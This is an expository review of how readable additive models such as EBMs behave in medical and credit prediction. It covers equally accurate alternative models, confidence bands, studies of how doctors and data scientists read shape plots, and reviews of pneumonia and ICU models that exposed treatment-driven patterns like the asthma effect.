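| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 25.5 |

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs based on the sum of ranks in this table. The sum combines accuracy, feature density, two measures of fidelity to the data, whether high accuracy goes with high fidelity, and the ability to reveal anomalies. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop EBMs. The EBM ranks first because of its accuracy, density and sharp jumps. On the two direct measures of fidelity, it ties with splines behind XGBoost and FLAM, so someone who wants curves that match the data would not choose it on this evidence. Chang and colleagues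 also left out the small datasets on which smoothing might help splines most.

Their best case for jumps comes from MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The EBM and FLAM both show a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The splines spread the drop over the range from 300 to 600 and underestimate the risk of patients in that range.

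The blood pressure example is weaker. The EBM's risk curve dips near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. They conclude that an algorithm's tendencies can affect the curve more than the process that produced the data. This also applies to their own example, since the dips at 175 and 225 in the real data might have appeared without any treatment threshold.

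### The whole set of good models

Comparing nine algorithms gives only nine sets of curves. A more systematic approach is to describe every model whose error is within a small margin of the best. These models form a Rashomon set, named after the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases where many different models predict about equally well.

*Understanding and Exploring the Whole Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of GAMs that use few inputs and have close to the lowest error. Once the inputs and bins are fixed, a GAM is defined by the heights of its steps. Near the best model, the error is approximately a quadratic function of changes in those heights, so the good models fill an ellipsoid in the space of possible heights. The method computes an ellipsoid for each of many selections of inputs. Users can then see how much the importance of an input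 varies across good models, or look for one that meets a requirement, such as a curve that never falls.

Correlated inputs stretch the ellipsoid. In a linear model with two standardised inputs whose correlation is 0.9, changing the slopes by d₁ and d₂ adds d₁² + 1.8d₁d₂ + d₂² to the mean squared error. Raising both slopes by d adds 3.8d², but raising one and lowering the other by d adds only 0.2d². For the same loss of accuracy, the slopes can therefore move more than four times as far in opposite directions as they can together. If the correlation were exactly 1, equal and opposite changes would add no error and the set would extend infinitely, as it does for the duplicated blood test.

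When the same method was applied to the PF ratio, 7,012 of 10,000 good models sampled from the set had the downward jump, and in some of the others the jump went up. So most good models support Chang and colleagues' reading, but an analyst who trained only one might have seen the opposite. The 70% depends on the margin and the sampling method, so it isn't the probability that the drop is real. The best evidence for the drop came from outside the curves, from the discovery that 332 was a filled-in average.

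Equally accurate models can also differ in structure. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that some GAMs use few inputs with complicated curves, while others predict as well from more inputs with simpler curves, and that some use interactions while others do not. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the outcome makes more models look about equally good. Deaths and loan defaults are noisy outcomes, so people who inspect medical and credit models should expect many alternatives.

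Rudin and colleagues argue that when many different models predict well, some of them are likely to be simple enough to understand, so nobody has to settle for a black box. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but having so many accurate models also makes it risky to treat the curves of any one readable model as facts about patients or borrowers. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one, which seems right, although experts then have several times as many plots to read.

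Retraining a model with different settings is an easy way to get alternatives, but it may miss many of them. In an example from *CASHomon Sets* (2026), a regression on 30 cases, varying the two settings of a penalised linear model reached only part of the set of good models. The paper also extends such sets to span several classes of model, so the comparison can include models other than GAMs.

### What confidence bands cover

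The error bars on an EBM's plots can make these problems look smaller than they are, because they show only how much the curves vary between subsets of the data. With the duplicated blood test, an EBM that takes small steps on each feature in turn would split the effect almost evenly between the two copies on every subset, so the bars would be narrow.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, replace this rule of thumb with a statistical theory. They had to change the algorithm to do so. Their versions average the trees instead of adding them up, which makes each curve settle, after many rounds, on a weighted combination of the training outcomes. The height of a curve at x then has a 95% confidence band of

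f̂(x) ± 1.96 × σ̂ × ‖r(x)‖,

where σ̂ estimates the size of the noise and ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. (Some versions also need rescaling.) If researchers repeatedly collected new data and refitted the model, about 95% of the bands at that x would contain the true height of the curve. This holds for one point at a time. A reader who scans hundreds of bins for a suspicious dip should expect some bands to miss.

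In a simulation with 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 inputs, bands from refitting ordinary EBMs on 250 resampled datasets contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time, not the intended 95%. The new method achieved about 95%, but its bands were roughly five to seven times as wide and it predicted less accurately than the EBM. These coverage figures are for the model as a whole, so they don't measure how misleading the default error bars on a single curve can be, but they are a reason to treat those bars with caution.

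The guarantee assumes that the truth is additive, that the noise has the same spread everywhere, and that the true curves have no jumps, although jumps are a main reason for using trees. The fastest version of the algorithm also needs the effects of different inputs not to overlap at all, which nearly rules out concurvity. Fang and colleagues call that assumption strong and offer a slower version with a weaker one. It requires the overlap between any two of the p inputs to be less than 1/(p−1), on a scale where 1 means that both inputs smooth the data in the same way. For the 46 inputs of the pneumonia model, that limit is about 0.02. They leave yes/no outcomes, such as death or default, to future work, along with interaction terms that share an input with another term.

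Even when every assumption holds, the bands show only how one algorithm's curve would vary with new data. They don't account for the choice of model class, so a spline fitted to the same patients could fall outside them and predict just as well. They also don't account for confounding. In the constructed hospital example, where all patients with condition A went to intensive care, an ordinary 95% interval for the −0.75 gap in log-odds would run from about −1.42 to −0.07 with 1,000 patients, and from −0.81 to −0.68 with 100,000 patients in the same proportions. Neither interval contains +0.81, the gap if nobody received intensive care.

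## Whether people can read the curves and judge them

An exact, stable plot doesn't help a reader who draws the wrong conclusion from it. Reading a plot correctly is a different skill from judging whether the model should use the pattern it shows. In the constructed hospital example, anyone can read that patients with condition A score 0.75 lower than the others, but judging that score requires knowing that those patients all went to intensive care.

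### Twelve doctors and eight plots

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), a study at University Hospital Münster in Germany, tested the same people on both reading and judging the plots. The team trained a GAM to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. Its inputs were the average and standard deviation of 17 measurements, and it had 34 curves and 34 heat maps. A machine-learning researcher and two doctors picked four of the curves and four of the heat maps for the test. In their opinion, half of these eight plots followed medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

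Twelve doctors from the hospital's anaesthesiology and intensive-care department watched a ten-minute introductory video and filled in a questionnaire while using interactive versions of the plots. For each plot, they read off the risk at a given value, found a value with a given risk, and marked three to five statements about the shape as true or false. One statement was that a breathing rate of 35 goes with a lower risk of death than a rate of 30. They then said whether they would include the plot in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

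The doctors read 91% of the values correctly, and most of their errors came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring bin. They marked 83% of the statements correctly. Their median certainty was "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels.

The 83% is less impressive given that doctors would get half the statements right by guessing. They would score about 83% if they knew the answers to two-thirds of the statements and guessed the rest. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate their understanding of the plots. The paper's standard error of 2 percentage points treats the 360 answers as independent, although only 12 people gave them.

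The doctors hardly agreed at all on which plots to keep:

| Group | Values read correctly | Statements marked correctly | Agreement on what to keep: alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doctors with a research background | 89% | 82% | 0.21 (−0.21 to 0.52) |
| 4 medical specialists | 100% | 89% | −0.06 (−0.22 to 0.08) |
| 4 residents | 84% | 78% | −0.12 (−0.29 to 0.02) |
| All 12 | 91% | 83% | 0.01 (−0.07 to 0.10) |

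The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the share of pairs of votes on the same plot that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if the pairs were drawn at random from all votes on all plots. Alpha is 1 if the doctors all vote the same way on each plot, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often. If half of all votes were for keeping the plot, an alpha of 0.01 would mean that two doctors looking at the same plot disagreed about half the time.

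The specialists read every value correctly and did best on the statements, but they agreed with one another no better than chance. There is no sign that better readers agree more, though the subgroup intervals are wide because there were only four doctors and eight plots.

Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They attribute it to different standards: some doctors kept many plots and would treat the model's output with caution, while others were stricter and kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge. How far this can explain an alpha near zero depends on how many doctors were strict. Suppose all twelve agreed that the same four plots contradicted medical knowledge. If six doctors kept every plot and six dropped those four, alpha would be 0.28, well above the reported interval. If only two were strict, alpha would be about 0.02, because agreement by chance is high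 when nearly every vote is to keep. So either few doctors were strict, or the doctors also disagreed about which plots were medically wrong. The second is plausible because the team that chose the plots also found it hard to decide whether some of them followed medical knowledge.

The study can't show whether either kind of doctor made the better choices. A plot that contradicts medical knowledge may still predict deaths well, and a plot that fits it may reflect past treatment, so the team's labels don't reliably show which plots would cause harm. The doctors also reviewed only eight plots, without the histograms and confidence intervals that a real reviewer could consult, and nobody measured how their decisions would have affected the model's predictions or patients. Such gaps are common. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred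 Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that researchers have not sufficiently validated the practical value of explanation methods in real settings. Of the 274 healthcare papers they examined closely, 84 had no user study.

### What makes a plot hard to read

In their written comments, the Münster doctors complained most often about heat maps with a weak signal and no sharp borders, and about curves whose risk fluctuates with small changes in the input (seven comments each). Five comments concerned bins so narrow that the doctors could barely find them with the cursor, and five more concerned strange risks at very high or very low values, where a few outliers share a wide bin.

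Some of these problems came from design choices. Hegselmann and colleagues put curves and heat maps on the same risk scale, which made most of the heat maps look pale. They also used the software's default of 256 bins per input, and they suggest using fewer.

The Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds up scores for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses, caused a harder problem. The model had one curve for the total and one for each part. Because the total is the sum of the parts, this is another case of concurvity, and a reader can't tell from any one of the four curves how much a poor motor response adds to the risk. Hegselmann and colleagues noticed the problem while preparing the questionnaire and concluded that readers must interpret such curves as a group, which loses much of the convenience of separate plots.

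Cutting the number of plots can also make predictions worse. A GAM trained on all 714 inputs of a standard version of this task had an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.850 for the model in the study. But nobody could review the larger model's 714 curves and more than 250,000 possible heat maps.

To find out which features of a curve demand the most effort, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, showed 144 curves from three kinds of GAM to 57 people recruited online. Participants rated the mental effort each curve required on a scale from 1 to 9, and at least 12 people rated every curve. The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs:

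effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula accounts for 86.4% of the variation in average effort between curves. It predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.4 for one with 6 and 7.1 for one with 50. Because of the logarithm, each additional kink adds less effort than the one before. In a preliminary analysis, more participants misread values on curves with a higher predicted effort.

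These results probably understate the difficulty for ordinary readers. Kruschel and colleagues gave 83 recruits a five-question test on line graphs and excluded the 26 who did not get a perfect score. They also removed the plot labels to isolate the effect of shape, so participants could not judge whether a curve made sense.

A curve that takes little effort to read can still mislead. A line that falls steadily has no kinks and a predicted effort of 1.7, whether it shows a real benefit or the effect of past treatment. Some kinks are useful warnings, like the sudden drop in risk at the filled-in PF ratio of 332. A developer who smoothed a curve or merged its bins to make it easier to read might erase such a warning.

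Interaction terms make reading harder because they spread the effect of one input over several plots. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day appeared in its own curve and in seven heat maps. A reader would have to add up the changes in all eight plots to work out how the prediction changes between 8 and 10 in the morning, and the answer would depend on other inputs, such as the weather and the season. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes replacing the heat maps with a few curves for each input, such as one for the hour on working days and another for the hour on days off. At 8 in the morning, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122.

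In an online test of this idea, 25 people answered questions about how the prediction changes with the hour. They got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with an ordinary curve and its heat maps. On the question of how long the hour takes to lower the prediction, they scored 40% and 12%. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better than the whole group with the heat maps, scoring 31%, but they scored 65% with the separate curves. The researchers did not counterbalance the order of the two displays or the datasets paired with them, so practice or an easier dataset could account for part of the gap.

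The Münster doctors, by contrast, did about as well on heat maps as on curves. But they answered questions about one heat map at a time, while the bike-rental questions required people to combine a curve with heat maps, which is necessary to know what a model does with an input.

Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps of current methods, including the EBM, are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or to check against what they know. Koike proposes restricting every two-input term to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, the restricted model's accuracy was comparable to that of standard GAMs and approached that of GAMs with ordinary interaction terms. These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether people would catch more errors by looking at bumps.

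### Readers who explain away what they see

Data scientists might do better than doctors, since they know how models go wrong. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 11 employees of a large technology company. Each received a dataset from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a tool for inspecting the model. Six used InterpretML's GAM plots, and the other five used SHAP, which computes Shapley values, on a boosted-tree model.

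Kaur and colleagues had built common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. This produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. When asked about the relationship between age and income, 4 of the 11 participants noticed something odd. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names, and three noticed that two inputs both recorded education. Participants did much better when the researchers directed them towards a problem. When asked about using a model trained on 1994 data today, 10 of the 11 doubted that it would work.

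On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as a success. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant with GAM plots saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant read the curve correctly but judged it poorly, and seems to have stopped questioning the spike because the plot showed it.

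Kaur and colleagues then ran a larger survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Half saw the normal displays, and the other half saw displays with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these nonsensical displays were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical of them than SHAP users. But few people in any group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and the nonsensical displays did not significantly lower people's ratings of whether the model was ready for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it as ready.

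GAM users also read their displays more accurately than SHAP users and found them less tiring. This favours GAMs, although the two tools described different models. Understanding was poor overall. Kaur and colleagues asked participants what the score axis on the single-input plots meant. Across both tools combined, 1.9% explained it accurately, 7.5% explained it partly, and 43% repeated the label. Nearly half got it wrong, often by mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

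More experienced participants read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. This is encouraging for review by experts, but the analysis was exploratory and the correlations were weak. For example, the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27.

The study of 11 data scientists is closer to the situation that matters than the study of the Münster doctors, because the researchers knew where the problems were. But every participant had one of the two tools, so we can't tell whether the plots helped them find more problems than they would have found by looking through the data. Kaur and colleagues also didn't measure how often participants flagged harmless patterns as problems. The participants had not built the model, had no stake in it, and worked on data that few of them knew well. A team that had spent months on its own loan model might notice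 more, or might be more inclined to explain a spike away.

Professional data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive viewer for GAMs, asked to use it in their own work. But wanting a tool is weak evidence that it helps people find faults, as a more recent experiment suggests.

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger and colleagues gave EBMs of bike rentals to 108 people with management experience and asked each to write five useful insights for a bike-sharing company. The participants received an interactive tutorial and could earn a bonus for good answers. They rated the models as highly useful, but their insights scored only about 1.9 out of 6 for being specific, drawing on the business context and combining several inputs. Most simply described the plots, for example by noting that rentals were busiest on Friday and Saturday. Because the marking scheme penalises short, correct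 observations, participants could have read the curves correctly and still scored low.

The same experiment tested whether people should choose among equally good models. Rosenberger and colleagues trained 92 EBMs that all explained at least 83% of the variation in rentals but differed in their number of inputs, bins and heat maps, and in whether certain curves could only rise or only fall. For 53 participants, an algorithm used each person's ratings of several models to pick one that suited them. It picked 44 different models in all. Personalizing the model made no significant difference to the quality of the insights. In medicine or credit it could also do harm, because a reader who prefers tidy curves might get a model without the suspicious dip.

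### Following a model and catching its mistakes

People can also use plots while making decisions, to check individual predictions. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to forecast hourly bike rentals with the help of a GAM. About half saw the model's six plots, and the others saw no explanation. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 63.9% of those with plots did so, compared with 60.2% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share who relied on it from 51.1% to 73.9%.

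The group with plots made slightly smaller errors, 108.8 bikes on average against 115.9, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect so small an effect reliably. Participants saw the plots before they knew that they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The study therefore shows that displaying plots once does little to change whether laypeople use a model. The model had no harmful pattern, so the study could not test whether people would detect one.

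Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice large mistakes. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments the model used either two or eight inputs. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

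In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. This ability is what people usually mean by interpretability. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where most would have done better to accept its predictions unchanged.

The crucial case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this price less than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

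In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of coefficients distracted people from the odd apartment, and that thinking about the apartment first prevented this. They tested this on 800 more people. Without a warning, those who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. With a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, both groups corrected it more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

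The effect is real but modest, as the test statistics in the three experiments that found it imply a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The participants were members of the public looking at a short list of coefficients. A GAM's curves contain more information than such a list, which might make the distraction worse, but doctors might be quicker to notice an unusual patient than laypeople are to notice an unusual apartment.

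The experiments studied people using a model on one case after another, whereas the safety argument for GAMs is mostly about people who review a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer an anecdote suggesting that transparency helps with that kind of review. They designed the odd apartments by looking at their own model's coefficients, which made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Unlike their participants, they were examining the model itself and looking for a way to make it fail.

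## What inspection found in medical models

Researchers discovered the best-known harmful pattern in a medical model in the mid-1990s, long before EBMs existed. A large American project was testing whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana and colleagues recount, the most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned, among others, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die.

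The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. As with condition A in the constructed example, sending asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

The neural network had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without the asthma input, but they decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix it by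 changing one weight.

This is good evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern before it hurts anyone, but weaker evidence for shape functions in particular. Asthma is a yes/no input, so its shape function has only two values, and a rule or a single weight shows the pattern just as clearly.

### The pneumonia data twenty years later

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with interaction terms on another of the project's datasets. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), who returned to the same data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, trace the records to 78 hospitals in 23 American states in 1987 and 1988. The 2015 team trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built a second model, which predicted whether patients leaving a large hospital would return within 30 days. On both tasks,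 the additive models were about as accurate as the unreadable ones:

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GAM with interaction terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The asthma pattern appeared again. Caruana had worked on the original project, so the team knew to look for it, and finding it confirmed that the plots could show a known problem. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had recognised in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also seek care earlier and receive more aggressive treatment.

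Lengerich and colleagues later estimated the size of these effects. Asthma lowers the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and chest pain by more than 30%. For a patient with the average risk of 10.86%, asthma would lower the prediction to about 8.9% and chest pain to below 7.9%. The chest pain effect, which went unnoticed for two decades, was therefore larger than the famous asthma effect. This is probably the pneumonia study's best argument for inspecting the whole model, since people who check only the inputs they already worry about would have missed it.

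Nobody has confirmed the explanation, though. Caruana and colleagues write that they would remove or edit the two terms if further investigation supported their suspicion. Lengerich and colleagues found that the effects do not depend on the type of model or the fitting algorithm, so they are probably not a quirk of EBMs, but their cause is still unknown. The model also has a separate curve for the number of other diseases a patient has, which rises slowly between one and three. If that count includes chronic lung disease, the model adds risk for the disease in one plot and subtracts it in another, and a reader who saw only the second plot would overestimate how protective the disease is in the model.

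The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, stays flat at a high level after about 85, and drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may change people's activity and health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. They attribute the drop above 100 to mild overfitting, because the data include very few patients over 95, but also mention that some people who reach that age may be genetically hardy. A heat map showed that cancer adds the most risk in the youngest adults, which they attribute to childhood cancers that doctors had not cured. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the team says it isn't clear which details of the age curve are real. If the drop above 100 is false, the model understates the risk for the few patients that old.

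The heart-rate curve led to a firmer discovery, which anyone could confirm by counting patients, without a theory about how doctors treat them. The curve's flat stretch made the team look at the data, where they found the gap between 38 and 125 and the zeros that stood for missing readings. According to Chen and colleagues, previous users of the dataset had not noticed this. A histogram of heart rates would also have revealed it.

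### A model with 4,456 terms

The readmission model was much larger. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on 100,823 from 2013. Across both groups, 8.91% of patients were readmitted within 30 days. The model had 3,956 inputs and, with interactions, 4,456 terms. The team did not try to examine the full model, which would take one reader more than 200 hours at three minutes a plot.

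Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. The first patient, with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, had been an inpatient 40 times, including 19 times in the past year. The second, also at 93%, had received several cancer drugs and drugs that suppress the immune system. The third had a typical risk of 8.7%. They say that the six terms for the second patient triple the odds of readmission. But the terms add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7, so even the people who built the model could misjudge what a height on its plots means.

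This exercise shows that three predictions rest on sensible inputs, but it was a poor way to look for another pattern like the asthma one. The asthma term was dangerous because it *lowered* the risk score, so a similar term would come last in a list ranked by how much each term raises a patient's risk.

Caruana and colleagues describe a few terms that lower the score for readmission risk. Patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year have a lower predicted risk, and many of them are dialysis patients who come in once or twice a week. Newborns also have a lower predicted risk, partly because hospitals don't send them home if they seem unwell. Both patterns plausibly reflect how the hospital cares for people, so they could mislead anyone who used the score to decide who needs less care. The team does not report changing either term.

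### Eighty-five plots in four hours

The most detailed record of a review comes from University Hospital Münster, where twelve doctors had earlier judged eight plots. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, trained an EBM to predict which patients would return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Their data covered 15,589 stays from 2006 to 2019, of which 5.7% had one of these outcomes. The team summarised 169 variables with measures such as the lowest value over 12 hours or the trend over three days. This gave 1,423 inputs, far too many to review. An automatic procedure then selected 80 curves and added five heat maps.

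Two senior physicians and the model's developer went through all 85 plots in four hours. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem to look for. They flagged 33 plots and removed 18 of them, sometimes for more than one reason:

| Problem | Plots flagged | Plots removed |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is not interpretable | 17 | 10 |
| The plot contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| The pattern is an artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
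| The plot reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |

The clearest success concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. One curve gave a lower risk to patients whose highest value in the past three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised from the accompanying histograms that the measurement procedure had changed since 2019. The dip came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients, so the model would have mispredicted the risk for future ones. The team, which had not heard the problem raised before, removed all five clotting-time curves.

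Hegselmann and colleagues write that finding and removing such components would have been impossible with a black box. This seems too strong for the clotting-time curves, because the histograms revealed the change, and anyone can draw histograms of a black box's inputs. Much of the review's value may be that it gave two experienced physicians a reason to look at every input. The curves also showed them what the model had learned from the old measurements.

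But the team made ten of its 18 removals, including all five heat maps, because it couldn't work out what the effect meant. Those removals may have been sensible, but they don't show that the plots contained harmful patterns. The records of the review are also slightly inconsistent. Hegselmann and colleagues present the curve for median haematocrit, the share of blood volume that consists of red cells, as a removed plot, but their list of removed plots doesn't include it. The curve shows a high risk between about 25% and 28.5% and a lower risk on either side, which contradicts medical knowledge.

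The reviewers flagged no disparities, but that is weak evidence that the model treated groups equally. The automatic selection had already dropped the patient's sex and route of admission, so the reviewers had no curve for sex to flag. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have removed important confounders and made them impossible to detect. A model without a curve for sex can still make worse predictions for women than for men, and comparing its errors in the two groups would show whether it does.

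The team's notes on its own behaviour may be the most useful part of the study. The reviewers tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence. When a curve was harder to interpret, they tended to trust that the algorithm had found something real, and they found it harder to justify removing the curve. Similarly, one of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues accepted an artificial spike because the plot showed it.

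The reviewers also struggled to decide which plots to remove, because most curves showed at least one problem to some degree. They removed a plot only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, so they kept the age curve despite a peak at 60 that nobody could explain. Hegselmann and colleagues expect another team would have made different choices.

The models often had several curves for the same measurement, which made removing individual curves less effective. The team removed the curves for a patient's lowest body temperature over the past day and over the past four hours but kept those for the median and the trend, which could still contain some of what the removed curves had captured.

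### Whether the review improved the model

Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that their review raised the model's performance on held-out data and suggest that the model now generalises better. Whether this holds depends on the comparison. Their main measure, the PR-AUC, averages the share of flagged patients who have the outcome as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lenient. Random guessing would score about 0.057 here. The ± figures are standard deviations over five splits of the data.

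| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM with all 1,423 curves | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| EBM with 80 curves | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| EBM with 80 curves and 5 heat maps, as reviewed | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| EBM with the 67 curves left after the review | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting (a black box) with 1,423 inputs | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.665 ± 0.036 |

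Both measures improved compared with the 85-plot model the team reviewed, but the heat maps had made that model worse. An EBM fits its curves before its heat maps, so deleting the five heat maps should roughly recover the 80-curve model. Compared with that model, also removing 13 curves lowered the PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.119 and left the AUC almost unchanged. The gain seems to come from dropping the heat maps, which a test on fresh data could have identified as a problem without any doctors.

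The drop of 0.011 is well within the spread between splits, so the review probably reduced accuracy very little. Even a larger drop would not have shown that the reviewers were wrong. Removing the asthma term from the pneumonia model would also make its predictions worse for patients who receive the same care as before. When a pattern comes from past treatment, accuracy on old records is not enough to judge whether it should be removed.

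The final model was not very accurate in absolute terms. At a threshold that caught half of the readmissions, only 11% of its alarms were correct, which is about eight false alarms for each true one. Hegselmann and colleagues tested everything on past records and do not report using the model on patients.

### Risk that jumps at round numbers

People can also use the curves to look for faults in medical practice, as Lengerich and colleagues do. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, and this can visibly affect the death rate around that number.

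Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 5% at a reading of 2 to 15% at a reading of 4, and that treatment brings it to 8% at any reading. Treatment therefore helps everyone with a reading above 2.6. If doctors start it only at 3.5, the death rate climbs to 12.5% just below 3.5 and then drops to 8%. Patients between 2.6 and 3.5 would have a lower risk if doctors started treatment at a lower reading. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop.

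Lengerich and colleagues search EBM curves for both shapes. To test for a jump, they compute

T = ℓ(curve with the jump) − ℓ(curve with a straight line in place of the jump),

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits the observed outcomes. A large T means that the jump helps to explain who died. For humps, they look for places where a curve changes from rising to falling. They ignore valleys, since many measurements have a healthy range in the middle. Repeating the fit on 100 resampled datasets shows how stable each result is. The jump test has a built-in tilt, however: training has fitted the jump to the data, but nobody refits the curve after inserting the straight line.

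In the pneumonia data, patients with a creatinine level above 5 mg/dL had a lower risk of death, although that level indicates advanced kidney failure. Risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen went from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then levelled off. The change at 40 was sharper for men than for women. The researchers interpret this as doctors following the threshold more strictly for men.

They then compared three successive releases of MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The largest release covers 76,540 hospital stays. Two of the strange patterns weakened over time. The steep rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen became much smaller, and the jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, though a jump at 80 remained in all three.

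Two other patterns persisted or grew. Patients with a blood sodium level above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145, although 155 is far more abnormal. In the newest data, risk was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. APACHE II and SOFA, two common scores of illness severity, both use a creatinine threshold of 3.5.

Using such a model to allocate care carries the same danger as with asthma, but Lengerich and colleagues also see an opportunity to help patients with moderately high readings by treating them sooner. To support this interpretation, they checked the treatment records and found that patients received more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where risk falls, and that use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6.

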